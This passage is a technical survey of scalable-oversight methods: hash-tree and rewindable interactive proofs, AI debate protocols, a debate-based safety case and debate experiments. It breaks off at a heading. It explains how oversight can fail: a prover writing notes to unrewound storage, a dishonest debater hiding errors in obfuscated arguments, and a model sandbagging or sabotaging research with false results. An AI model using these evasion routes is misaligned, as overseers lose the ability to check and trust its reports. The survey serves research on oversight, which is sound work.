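A hash tree commits the prover to what it recorded, but the verifier still has to check whether the record is correct. The algebra used to check exact calculations fails when a step depends on somebody's judgment. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a model that writes a long legal contract. A human expert has to decide whether each passage is acceptable, and having the expert read the whole contract every time the developers need one piece of training feedback would cost far too much.

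Computer scientists model the expert as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult but not inspect. They can also model a database or the web this way. An interactive proof relativizes if it still works no matter which oracle the computation consults. Shamir's theorem does not relativize, because it relies on sumcheck.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers an interactive proof relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes, meaning that its guarantees hold for any oracle. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that such guarantees are preferable because nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do.

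No efficient proof can cover every computation that uses an oracle. Suppose a computation asks a million unrelated yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. A prover can reverse the result by lying about a single answer. If the oracle's answers are random, the verifier can't use the other 999,999 to locate the lie, so it has to check nearly every answer. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves more generally that no short proof exists for computations that query a random oracle, even if the parties may interact and the scheme only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

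One solution is to add a second AI that looks for the lie, as in debate. This works if one side is honest. Chen and colleagues instead keep a single prover and restrict the computations.

### Robust computations

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose an AI must predict an expert's answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions about a company's records and report whether most are yes. If the expert would say yes to 6,000, the AI would have to falsify 1,000 answers to report the opposite. Here ε is just under 10%, and 20 random checks would miss all the false answers only 12% of the time.

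The protocol that Chen and colleagues build on this has three stages:

1. The AI runs the whole computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over the record.
2. It proves that the record leads to the reported output if one takes the recorded answers as given. This part involves no oracle, so a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992 can handle it in a short exchange.
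3. The verifier draws 2/ε entries at random. The AI opens them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the AI sent no root at the start, it could correct the drawn entries after learning which were drawn. If it skipped the second stage, it could submit a truthful record that does not support its output. With both the root and the second stage, a false output requires more than a fraction ε of the entries to be false, and 2/ε draws miss all the false entries with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%. Allowing for the other ways to cheat, the theorem bounds the total error by one half, and repeating the protocol lowers it.

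Chen and colleagues also give a version that needs no cryptography, but the verifier's work then grows with the number of oracle calls and the depth of the computation. In a separate result, they drop robustness and assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then needs only one query, at a random point. This can work for a database, which can be extended to a polynomial in the same way as the table of acquaintances in the triangle example. It does not work for a human expert who judges contracts, because a random point between two contracts is not a contract the expert can judge.

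### Saving the model, asking, and asking again

A verifier that runs the AI model on its own machine can save the model's state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this in place of the hash tree. They call the result a rewindable interactive proof:

1. The model runs the computation and works out a coded record of it, with every oracle answer and every intermediate result. It keeps the record instead of sending it.
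2. The verifier saves the model's state and asks for one symbol of the record.
3. The verifier restores the saved state and asks for another symbol. The restored model has no trace of the earlier question.
4. By repeating this, the verifier checks that the record leads to the reported output. The check takes several rounds, and the verifier saves a new state in each.
5. The verifier draws about 1.8/ε oracle calls at random, recovers the recorded question and answer for each with the model's help, and puts the questions to the oracle.

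After each restore, the model's reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question. Its reply to every possible question is therefore fixed once the state is saved. If the model uses random numbers to choose its words, the saved state has to include the source of those numbers, or the same question could get different replies after different restores.

The verifier needs only a few symbols because of the coding. As in the coding of stored files, the codes of two different records differ in a large share of their symbols, so the model cannot hide a local change.

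Rewinding keeps the answers fixed but doesn't guarantee that they are true. A model that has claimed five primes could still list 2, 3 and 5 for the lower range and, after a restore, 5 and 7 for the upper one. But the judge would then have both lists, and the model would have given the second without knowing about the first.

Guan and colleagues prove that an honest model always passes and that a false output passes with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The 1/3 is the sum of the bounds for three ways to cheat. An invalid record passes the check in step 4 at most 1/12 of the time. A model with a valid record can misreport the drawn entries, which succeeds at most 1/12 of the time. Otherwise, a false output passes only if the draw misses every false oracle answer, which happens at most 1/6 of the time. The verifier can reduce the error by restoring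 the model to its starting state and repeating the protocol with new random choices. Ten runs bring the error below one in 59,000 but require ten times as many oracle queries.

A 1988 interactive proof gets a similar effect by using two provers that cannot communicate, like suspects questioned in separate rooms. A restored model is like the second suspect, because it has no access to the questions put to the first. Two separate provers can imitate a rewindable one, but in Guan and colleagues' general conversion, the second prover confirms only one of the first prover's answers. With 100 questions, this lowers the guaranteed chance of catching a false claim from two thirds to less than 1%.

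### Rewinding compared with a hash tree

The two methods suit different situations:

| | Hash tree | Rewinding |
|---|---|---|
| What fixes the answers | A short message sent before the questions | A saved state of the model |
| Can the prover run on its own machine? | Yes | No, the verifier has to control the machine |
| Does it resist unlimited computing power? | No | Yes |
| What breaks it | Two inputs with the same hash | Memory that the verifier does not restore |

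Hash functions and other cryptographic tools rely on unproven assumptions, and AI is being used to scrutinize such assumptions more closely. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-found argument against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Another paper builds on these arguments to derive a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which many digital signatures rely on. Guan and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt whether AI oversight should depend on cryptography, although none of it is about finding two inputs with the same hash.

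Rewinding can also be faster than hash-tree commitments. Guan and colleagues replaced these commitments with rewinding in Flock, a proof system for large batches of hash calculations. The prover ran about 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast, and at the largest size its time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds. Some of the gain came from a lower security setting. Flock needs a wide security margin because a prover that gets its challenges from a hash can retry in private until an attempt succeeds, whereas a rewound prover gets one attempt per run and the verifier sees any failure.

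### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the costs of their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that sees only six of the lit pixels in an image and guesses the digit. It was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation asked the classifier about many views of one image and reported whether a majority voted for a given digit. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million), and the researchers set the protocol's error to about one in a trillion. These are medians over up to 50 images:

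| Views | Oracle queries by the verifier | Verifier's time relative to direct calculation | Prover's time relative to direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.2 times | 61 times |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of queries barely changes because it depends on ε, not on the number of views. The median ε was about 0.31 throughout, and at that value 77 checks are enough to bring the chance of missing every false answer below the target.

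The verifier saved time only when there were about seven million views or more. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance and each query was a quick table lookup. If every query meant running a large model or paying an expert, the saving in queries would matter most, and the protocol would be worthwhile for much smaller computations.

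The experiment provides little evidence about which real tasks qualify, because Guan and colleagues chose images for which ε was at least 1/8 at the smallest size. They also point out that the verifier doesn't need a prover to check a majority vote, since it could sample about 76 views and count the votes. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more with the answers than count them, or chooses later questions based on earlier ones, and the test did neither. The prover was ordinary software that followed the rules, so the runs measured the resources the protocol uses, while the protection against lies rests on the proof. The timings also assume that saving and restoring take no time, although every restore of a real model would require copying its state.

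The researchers calculated ε exactly for each image to set the number of checks. That requires knowing how all the views voted, which is the work the verifier is meant to avoid. In practice, someone would have to assume a value for ε. If the expert in the earlier example would say yes to 5,100 of the 10,000 questions instead of 6,000, ε would be about 1%, and the verifier would need about 180 queries per run instead of 18.

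### Memory outside the saved state

Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover can use storage that the verifier does not rewind. Suppose the model can write to a file, and it saves its answer there when asked about entry 17. The verifier then restores the model to its earlier state and asks about entry 52, but the model reads the file and picks an answer consistent with the first. Because its answers can now depend on earlier questions, the proof of soundness no longer applies.

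Many AI agents work with such tools. A database, a web page that accepts text or a second running copy of the model could hold the note just as well as a file. In principle, even a clock could help the model by showing that time has passed since its state was saved. The verifier therefore has to cut the model off from all of these or restore them together with it, for example by running everything inside a virtual machine and saving and restoring the whole machine.

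A customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot do this, because the provider controls the computer and could keep a log of every question. A hash tree is a better choice for this customer because it binds the provider regardless of what records the provider keeps.

### How robust is human judgment?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a handful of their answers means little. The researchers also suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

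The contract example is a hard case for the protocol. If a contract has 500 passages and all of them must be right, a single bad passage makes it unacceptable. A prover can hide that passage by falsifying one answer in 500. The protocol would then require at least 1,000 checks, twice as many as there are passages. Using three experts per passage does not help, because the prover then has to falsify two answers out of 1,500, an even smaller share. The kind of coding that protects stored files does not help either, because an expert cannot judge a coded mixture of passages.

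Asking several people reduces accidental mistakes. If three experts are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if they all share a misconception, the majority is wrong as often as any one of them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that the biases of human evaluators can lead to such systematic errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect these errors to be common in AI alignment research, where many tasks have no clear criteria for success. They also say that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that are likely to be wrong together.

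The proofs also treat the oracle as a fixed function that the prover can consult freely. But a model can only predict what an expert would say, and the expert may answer differently on another day. An honest model whose record matches the expert 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of passing 76 checks in a row. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but would need more checks to stay equally safe.

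*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, modifies debate to tolerate human error. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, argues for a statement, and her opponent, Bob, may overrule up to that fraction of the human answers. Bob has to decide in advance which answers to overrule, but the list would be far too long to write out, so a saved copy of Bob takes its place. The verifier asks the copy whether to overrule a particular answer, resets it after each question, and samples questions to check that it does not overrule too many. If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice would win exactly when she has an argument that survives that many human errors.

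All of this depends on which questions the fraction refers to. People may be right about 99% of the questions they are normally asked, but trained debaters could steer towards the unusual ones that people get wrong. A single prover can do something similar if it wrote the material under review. For example, it can phrase a contract so that experts misjudge the clauses that matter.

Measuring ε is difficult too. In the discussion below the post, a commenter asked how to do this for questions with no known right answer. The reply suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions, or raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little. The second method finds roughly the largest tolerance at which the system still makes useful progress, which may be smaller than the true rate of human error.

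Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust. Majority votes and averages often are, unless the result is close. Reviewing a contract with one dangerous clause is not, so somebody has to point to the clause. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports that, with two competing AIs, a fixed number of human judgments can be enough for a computation of any length, provided it breaks down into steps a person can judge.

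## How debate uses a second AI to find the weak point

A judge who has to approve a 500-passage contract written by an AI may not know which passage to ask about. If the judge knows less than the AI, they may also read a dangerous clause without recognizing the danger. In debate, a second AI reads the whole contract and wins if it can show the judge a real fault. The judge then examines only the disputed passage.

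Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described this as a game for training AI systems:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes both debaters better at winning.

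The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, being honest is the best way to win a debate, and the trained model can later answer questions without one.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen Bali after Bob's first statement and Alaska after Alice's reply, so the debate continues even after the judge feels sure, until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

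### One path through a tree

A debate can test a large claim by following a single path through the smaller claims that support it. Irving and colleagues use the counting of primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge can add and can tell whether one small number is prime, but has no time to test them all. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in two and gives a count for each half, and Bob disputes one of them:

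| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 97 + 76 | 97 + 75 | upper half |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 38 + 38 | 38 + 37 | upper half |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 20 + 18 | 19 + 18 | lower half |
| 768 to 895 | 20 | 10 + 10 | 10 + 9 | upper half |
| 832 to 895 | 10 | 5 + 5 | 5 + 4 | upper half |
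| 864 to 895 | 5 | 1 + 4 | 1 + 3 | upper half |
| 880 to 895 | 4 | 3 + 1 | 3 + 0 | upper half |
| 888 to 895 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | upper half |
| 892 to 895 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | upper half |
| 894 to 895 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | upper half |

This leaves only the number 895, which Alice has to call prime. It ends in 5, so the judge can see that it isn't prime, and Bob wins. If Alice had given the true total and the true count for each half, Bob would have had to dispute a true statement every time and would have lost.

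The judge checked ten additions and one number instead of 1,024 numbers. Because each round halves the range, a range of about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds. This worked only because Bob knew which half was wrong. If Bob had tossed a coin each time, one debate in 1,024 would have reached 895.

### What debate can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm to work out which questions a debate can settle. Without debaters, the algorithm can answer only questions that it can solve by itself. If one AI may show it a solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP, which contains the problems whose answers have short written proofs. If Alice makes a statement x and Bob replies with y, Alice's claim about a question q should win when

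there is an x such that, for every y, the judge H(q, x, y) says yes.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow up to a fixed power of the question's length, these formulas can express every problem in PSPACE. Debate can't go beyond that class, because a computer with limited memory can work out who wins by trying one line of play at a time and reusing the memory. The result is therefore called DEBATE = PSPACE.

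Shamir's theorem gives the same class, PSPACE, for a single prover. The protocol in its proof uses algebra to catch a false step. In debate, Bob finds that step instead, so debate also works when a step depends on human judgment.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. In practice, they should at least be about equally able. If Alice can count primes and Bob can't, Bob doesn't know which half to dispute. Irving and colleagues would therefore train a model against copies of itself. The debaters also need opposing goals, so that whichever one is right gains by defending the truth. Finally, the judge has to be right about small steps, because only one step reaches the judge and a mistake there can reverse the result. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and leave it to experiments to determine whether people can judge well enough.

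Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob names a step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that step's number, result and two inputs, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or 23 bits for about a million gates. They also prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length. They again assume all-powerful debaters, and they count bits rather than the time a person needs to understand them.

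### Keeping honesty affordable

In the original theory, the honest debater may need exponentially many steps to win, which no real system can carry out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, redesigned the game so that the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Alice writes out all the working, Bob checks it and objects to one step, and the judge rules on that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the working is. (For long computations, the protocol also lets the parties question separate copies of each debater.)

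This method suits the contract well because Bob can read 500 passages with little effort, and the judge reads only the one Bob picks. The single-prover protocol of Chen and colleagues would need at least 1,000 checks.

People don't always agree about a step, so a second version lets Alice give a probability. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn and tells Alice to leave out badly designed studies. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes the prediction, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

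Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit the protocol to computations with a bounded sensitivity K, which means that if no individual probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K points. The number of human answers the protocol needs grows with K², but not with the length of the computation. For K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million answers to the disputed question, though a tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough.

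A more basic restriction is that Alice must write out the entire argument in steps that people could check if they had the time. For a long piece of software, that could mean explaining why every part of the code works. The prime-counting debate avoided this because Alice gave details only for the ranges that Bob disputed.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In experiments with physics puzzles, Barnes and Christiano's team found a serious problem with such step-by-step debates. A dishonest debater could support a false answer with a long argument containing an error that neither debater could locate. The team called this an obfuscated argument.

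For example, let x be the product of two different, very large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of x, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob would have to find the factor to know which. If he guesses, and Alice splits the chosen range into ten again each time, the chance that he has chosen the range that contains the factor every time after five guesses is 1 in 100,000.

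Bob can truthfully say that one of the ten claims must be false. But the judge can't let Bob win for saying so, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about every long honest argument. Checking a single step would rarely help the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost every step in a dishonest argument is right too.

A judge might learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring, but the team found no such giveaway in the physics arguments. Honest arguments were also long and could fail because of one bad step. The team concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. That requires the argument to be either fairly short or so robust that it would take many errors to make its conclusion false.

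### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task. Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim and only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice receives a small starting reward if her answer matches one drawn at random with Bob's probability.
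2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A program works out how likely the original claim would be if Bob's new probabilities were right. If this differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction that Alice predicted, Alice gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses the same amount. Bob's score is the reverse of Alice's.
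5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it, for higher stakes.
6. At the last level, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

In the factoring example, Bob assigns zero probability to the claim that x is prime, so Alice gets no starting reward. Bob then gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor and says that exactly one of them does contain one. These figures are consistent with his first answer. If the debate ended there and the judge could check a range, Alice could pick one and say that 90% is too low. She would gain 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and lose 0.9 in the tenth, so on average she would gain nothing. She could expect to gain only if she knew where the factor was.

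If Alice is honest and Bob is lying, Bob must eventually correct the false estimates or lose when the human gives a judgment. The stakes rise each round so that Alice gains more at that point than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

### What the stability assumption costs

Bob's new role lets him defeat some honest arguments with small doubts. Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong, which lets him give each step a 99% chance of being right and still hold that the conclusion is certainly false. Alice knows that all the steps are right, but she can win only a little because Bob's estimate for each step is off by just one percentage point.

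Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρε. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. Now suppose the claim is that more than half of 30 studies are sound and show that caffeine helps, and 20 of them meet both conditions. At least five of those 20, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4.

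The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice knows only unstable arguments for it. It still rejects false claims, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check the mathematical parts and debate to check the rest.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The bound on Bob's computing work contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few at a time. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists, and its method of constructing one needs the true answers, so training would have to find Bob in some other way. An early version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, and the July 2026 revision corrects the definition.

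### A random choice that is good enough

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge can check it.

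Bob can catch Alice by picking subclaims at random, without knowing which are false. If Alice falsely claims that 20 of the 30 caffeine studies support her, at least five of those 20 subclaims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the debate goes three levels deep, with the same margin at each, Bob catches her at least once in 4³ = 64 debates on average. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would catch her with 95% probability. Checking all the claims at the lowest level would take 27,000 judgments.

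If Alice's claim rests on 16 studies out of 30, one wrong study would overturn the majority, so the sensitivity is 16. If the limit were 5, for example, she would lose even if she were right. The ten ranges in the factoring example would also exceed that limit, because their sensitivity is 10.

In this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, whereas in the prover-estimator protocol Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that learns about human judgment only by asking for answers can do much better. For an argument d levels deep, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρᵈ such answers. Better rules alone therefore won't solve the problem of sensitive arguments. Researchers would have to use some further fact about how people judge, or perhaps about the limits of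 what Alice can compute.

Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of many vague judgments. That is a good reply for claims about a body of research, but it's less convincing for a contract or a security review, where one bad item does decide the matter. Doubly-efficient debate can handle those cases if Alice can write out the whole argument and Bob can recognise the bad item. The problem remains unsolved for sensitive arguments too large to write out.

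### When the judge is wrong

All these proofs assume that the judge's answers are correct or vary randomly around the correct value, so they don't hold if the judge is systematically biased. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it.

Two theoretical papers describe how debate could fail even without such a bias. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) treats competitive debate as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that can be sent without penalty. Because both debaters want to persuade, there is an equilibrium in which their messages carry no information and the judge would do just as well to ignore them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calculates that when a weak judge can hardly tell the two sides apart,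 the accuracy of debate falls to about one half. It proposes letting the two AIs reach agreement so that the outcome doesn't always depend on the judge, but two similar models may agree on the same mistake.

Defenders of debate can answer that its rules are meant to prevent such cheap talk. In the prime-counting debate, Alice's statements commit her to calling 895 prime, and the judge can check that without trusting anyone. The disagreement is therefore about how often real questions break down into steps a judge can check. The theorems don't settle this, because they assume such steps exist.

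One response to systematic bias is to design the rules for a fallible judge. The UK AI Security Institute did this by letting Bob overrule a small share of the human answers. A commenter on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* objected that this could give Bob too much power. The answers that matter to one question may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and Bob could use his whole allowance on them. Alice would then lose even when she is right, unless she can prove her claim without those answers.

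*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) studies a related setup in which one AI flags suspicious answers for a judge who makes mistakes. The judge also reviews a random share of the unflagged answers, so that AI can't hide errors by never flagging anything. But the judge's accuracy on the selected cases may differ from its average accuracy, and it can change as the AIs adapt. A developer who measured the judge's error rate before training would have to measure it again afterwards, on the questions that the trained debaters bring up.

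### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Four things would have to be true:

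1. **Training has worked.** Both debaters play close to their best, and neither deliberately avoids strategies that would earn it more reward. A model might do this to keep training from reinforcing those strategies.
2. **Playing well means being honest.** In such play, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. This requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments cannot beat, and human judgments that usually reward the right answer.
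3. **The system stays honest in use.** The company keeps running debates about the system's current work and retrains it on the results, so the error rate stays below a set limit.
4. **The remaining errors are tolerable.** No small number of bad answers can cause a disaster.

To meet the fourth condition, Buhl and colleagues would use two copies of the system. One advises the staff but cannot run code. The other runs experiments in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a report, after which its environment is reset. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions about values and assume that the system is only slightly better than humans.

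The first condition is far from being met, since nobody can reliably show that a model isn't holding back. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's score barely falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing close to her best.

Some of the same people have criticised the second condition. Buhl, Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, in their paper with Bowkis, expect systematic human error in alignment research, which is the work that the system in the safety case would do. If human judges share a bias towards optimistic safety results, debate could train the system to produce such results.

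*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a different objection. Debaters who follow the rules and say only true things may still pass on undesirable information through what they write. An error rate would not reveal this, because none of the statements would be false.

Buhl and colleagues accept that the case isn't strong enough to rely on today, but defend the approach by arguing that each gap is a fairly well-defined research problem. For instance, showing that a model has not passed up available reward doesn't require anyone to define or detect scheming. They also propose combining debate with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, so that the case would not fail if any one argument did.

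## What debate experiments have found

Most debate experiments test whether a debate helps a judge pick the right answer. Others, mostly from 2026, train a model on debates and test whether it then gives better answers without an opponent. A debate format that helps judges may still fail in training, because training gives the debaters thousands of chances to learn what fools the judge.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer. In the standard version, the assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

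### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The first experiments used reading comprehension. A judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long text that only the debaters had read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write one argument for each answer, which did not make the judges more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

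Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with stronger debaters and longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate before the debaters could respond to the judge's latest thinking. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

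In a study published a few months later, AI debaters were good enough to help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories and found large gains for both people and AI judges:

| Help for the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

They also made the AIs more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. The AI judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. At least on these questions, persuasiveness helped the judge find the truth only when the AI had an opponent.

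Much of this success is explained by the story being hidden from the judge, who can learn a great deal from a few genuine quotes even if the argument around them is weak. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added problems in mathematics, programming and logic that the judge could read in full. On those problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

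### People who start with the wrong belief

Judges outside a laboratory often have an opinion before the debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. The participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft or concerned only exploratory research. About half of the participants began with a true general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three turns of up to 100 words each. In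 all, 507 people took part in five experiments, which included these:

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate, then discussion among the judges | 52.0% | 62.2% |

Of the changes in the table, only the gain from debate in the first row was statistically significant. It is stronger evidence that the judges improved than that they judged well. The percentages imply that 92 people judged those debates and 53 ended up right. If all 92 had tossed a coin, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

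Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by pooling the judges' verdicts after the debate and giving confident judges more weight. Letting the judges talk to each other added nothing to what the debate had already achieved. Confidence also helped predict whether an individual judge was right. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, although only about a quarter of the judges were that confident.

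### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI models that scored below the debaters on standard tests. This table shows how some of them did when the researchers had not told them what to believe:

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
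| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of the models probably knew the facts already, so the debate could add little, but the dishonest debater could talk them out of correct answers. Consultancy was no safer, lowering Claude Sonnet 4's score from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief, which put the larger ones near 50% at the start. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the other large models barely changed. These instructions are an imperfect substitute for a belief, because the researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the instruction to hold the belief.

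Panels of identical AI judges tended to agree on the majority view, whether or not it was right. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from several models and assigned different personas. The experiment did not separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

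### When a critic helps

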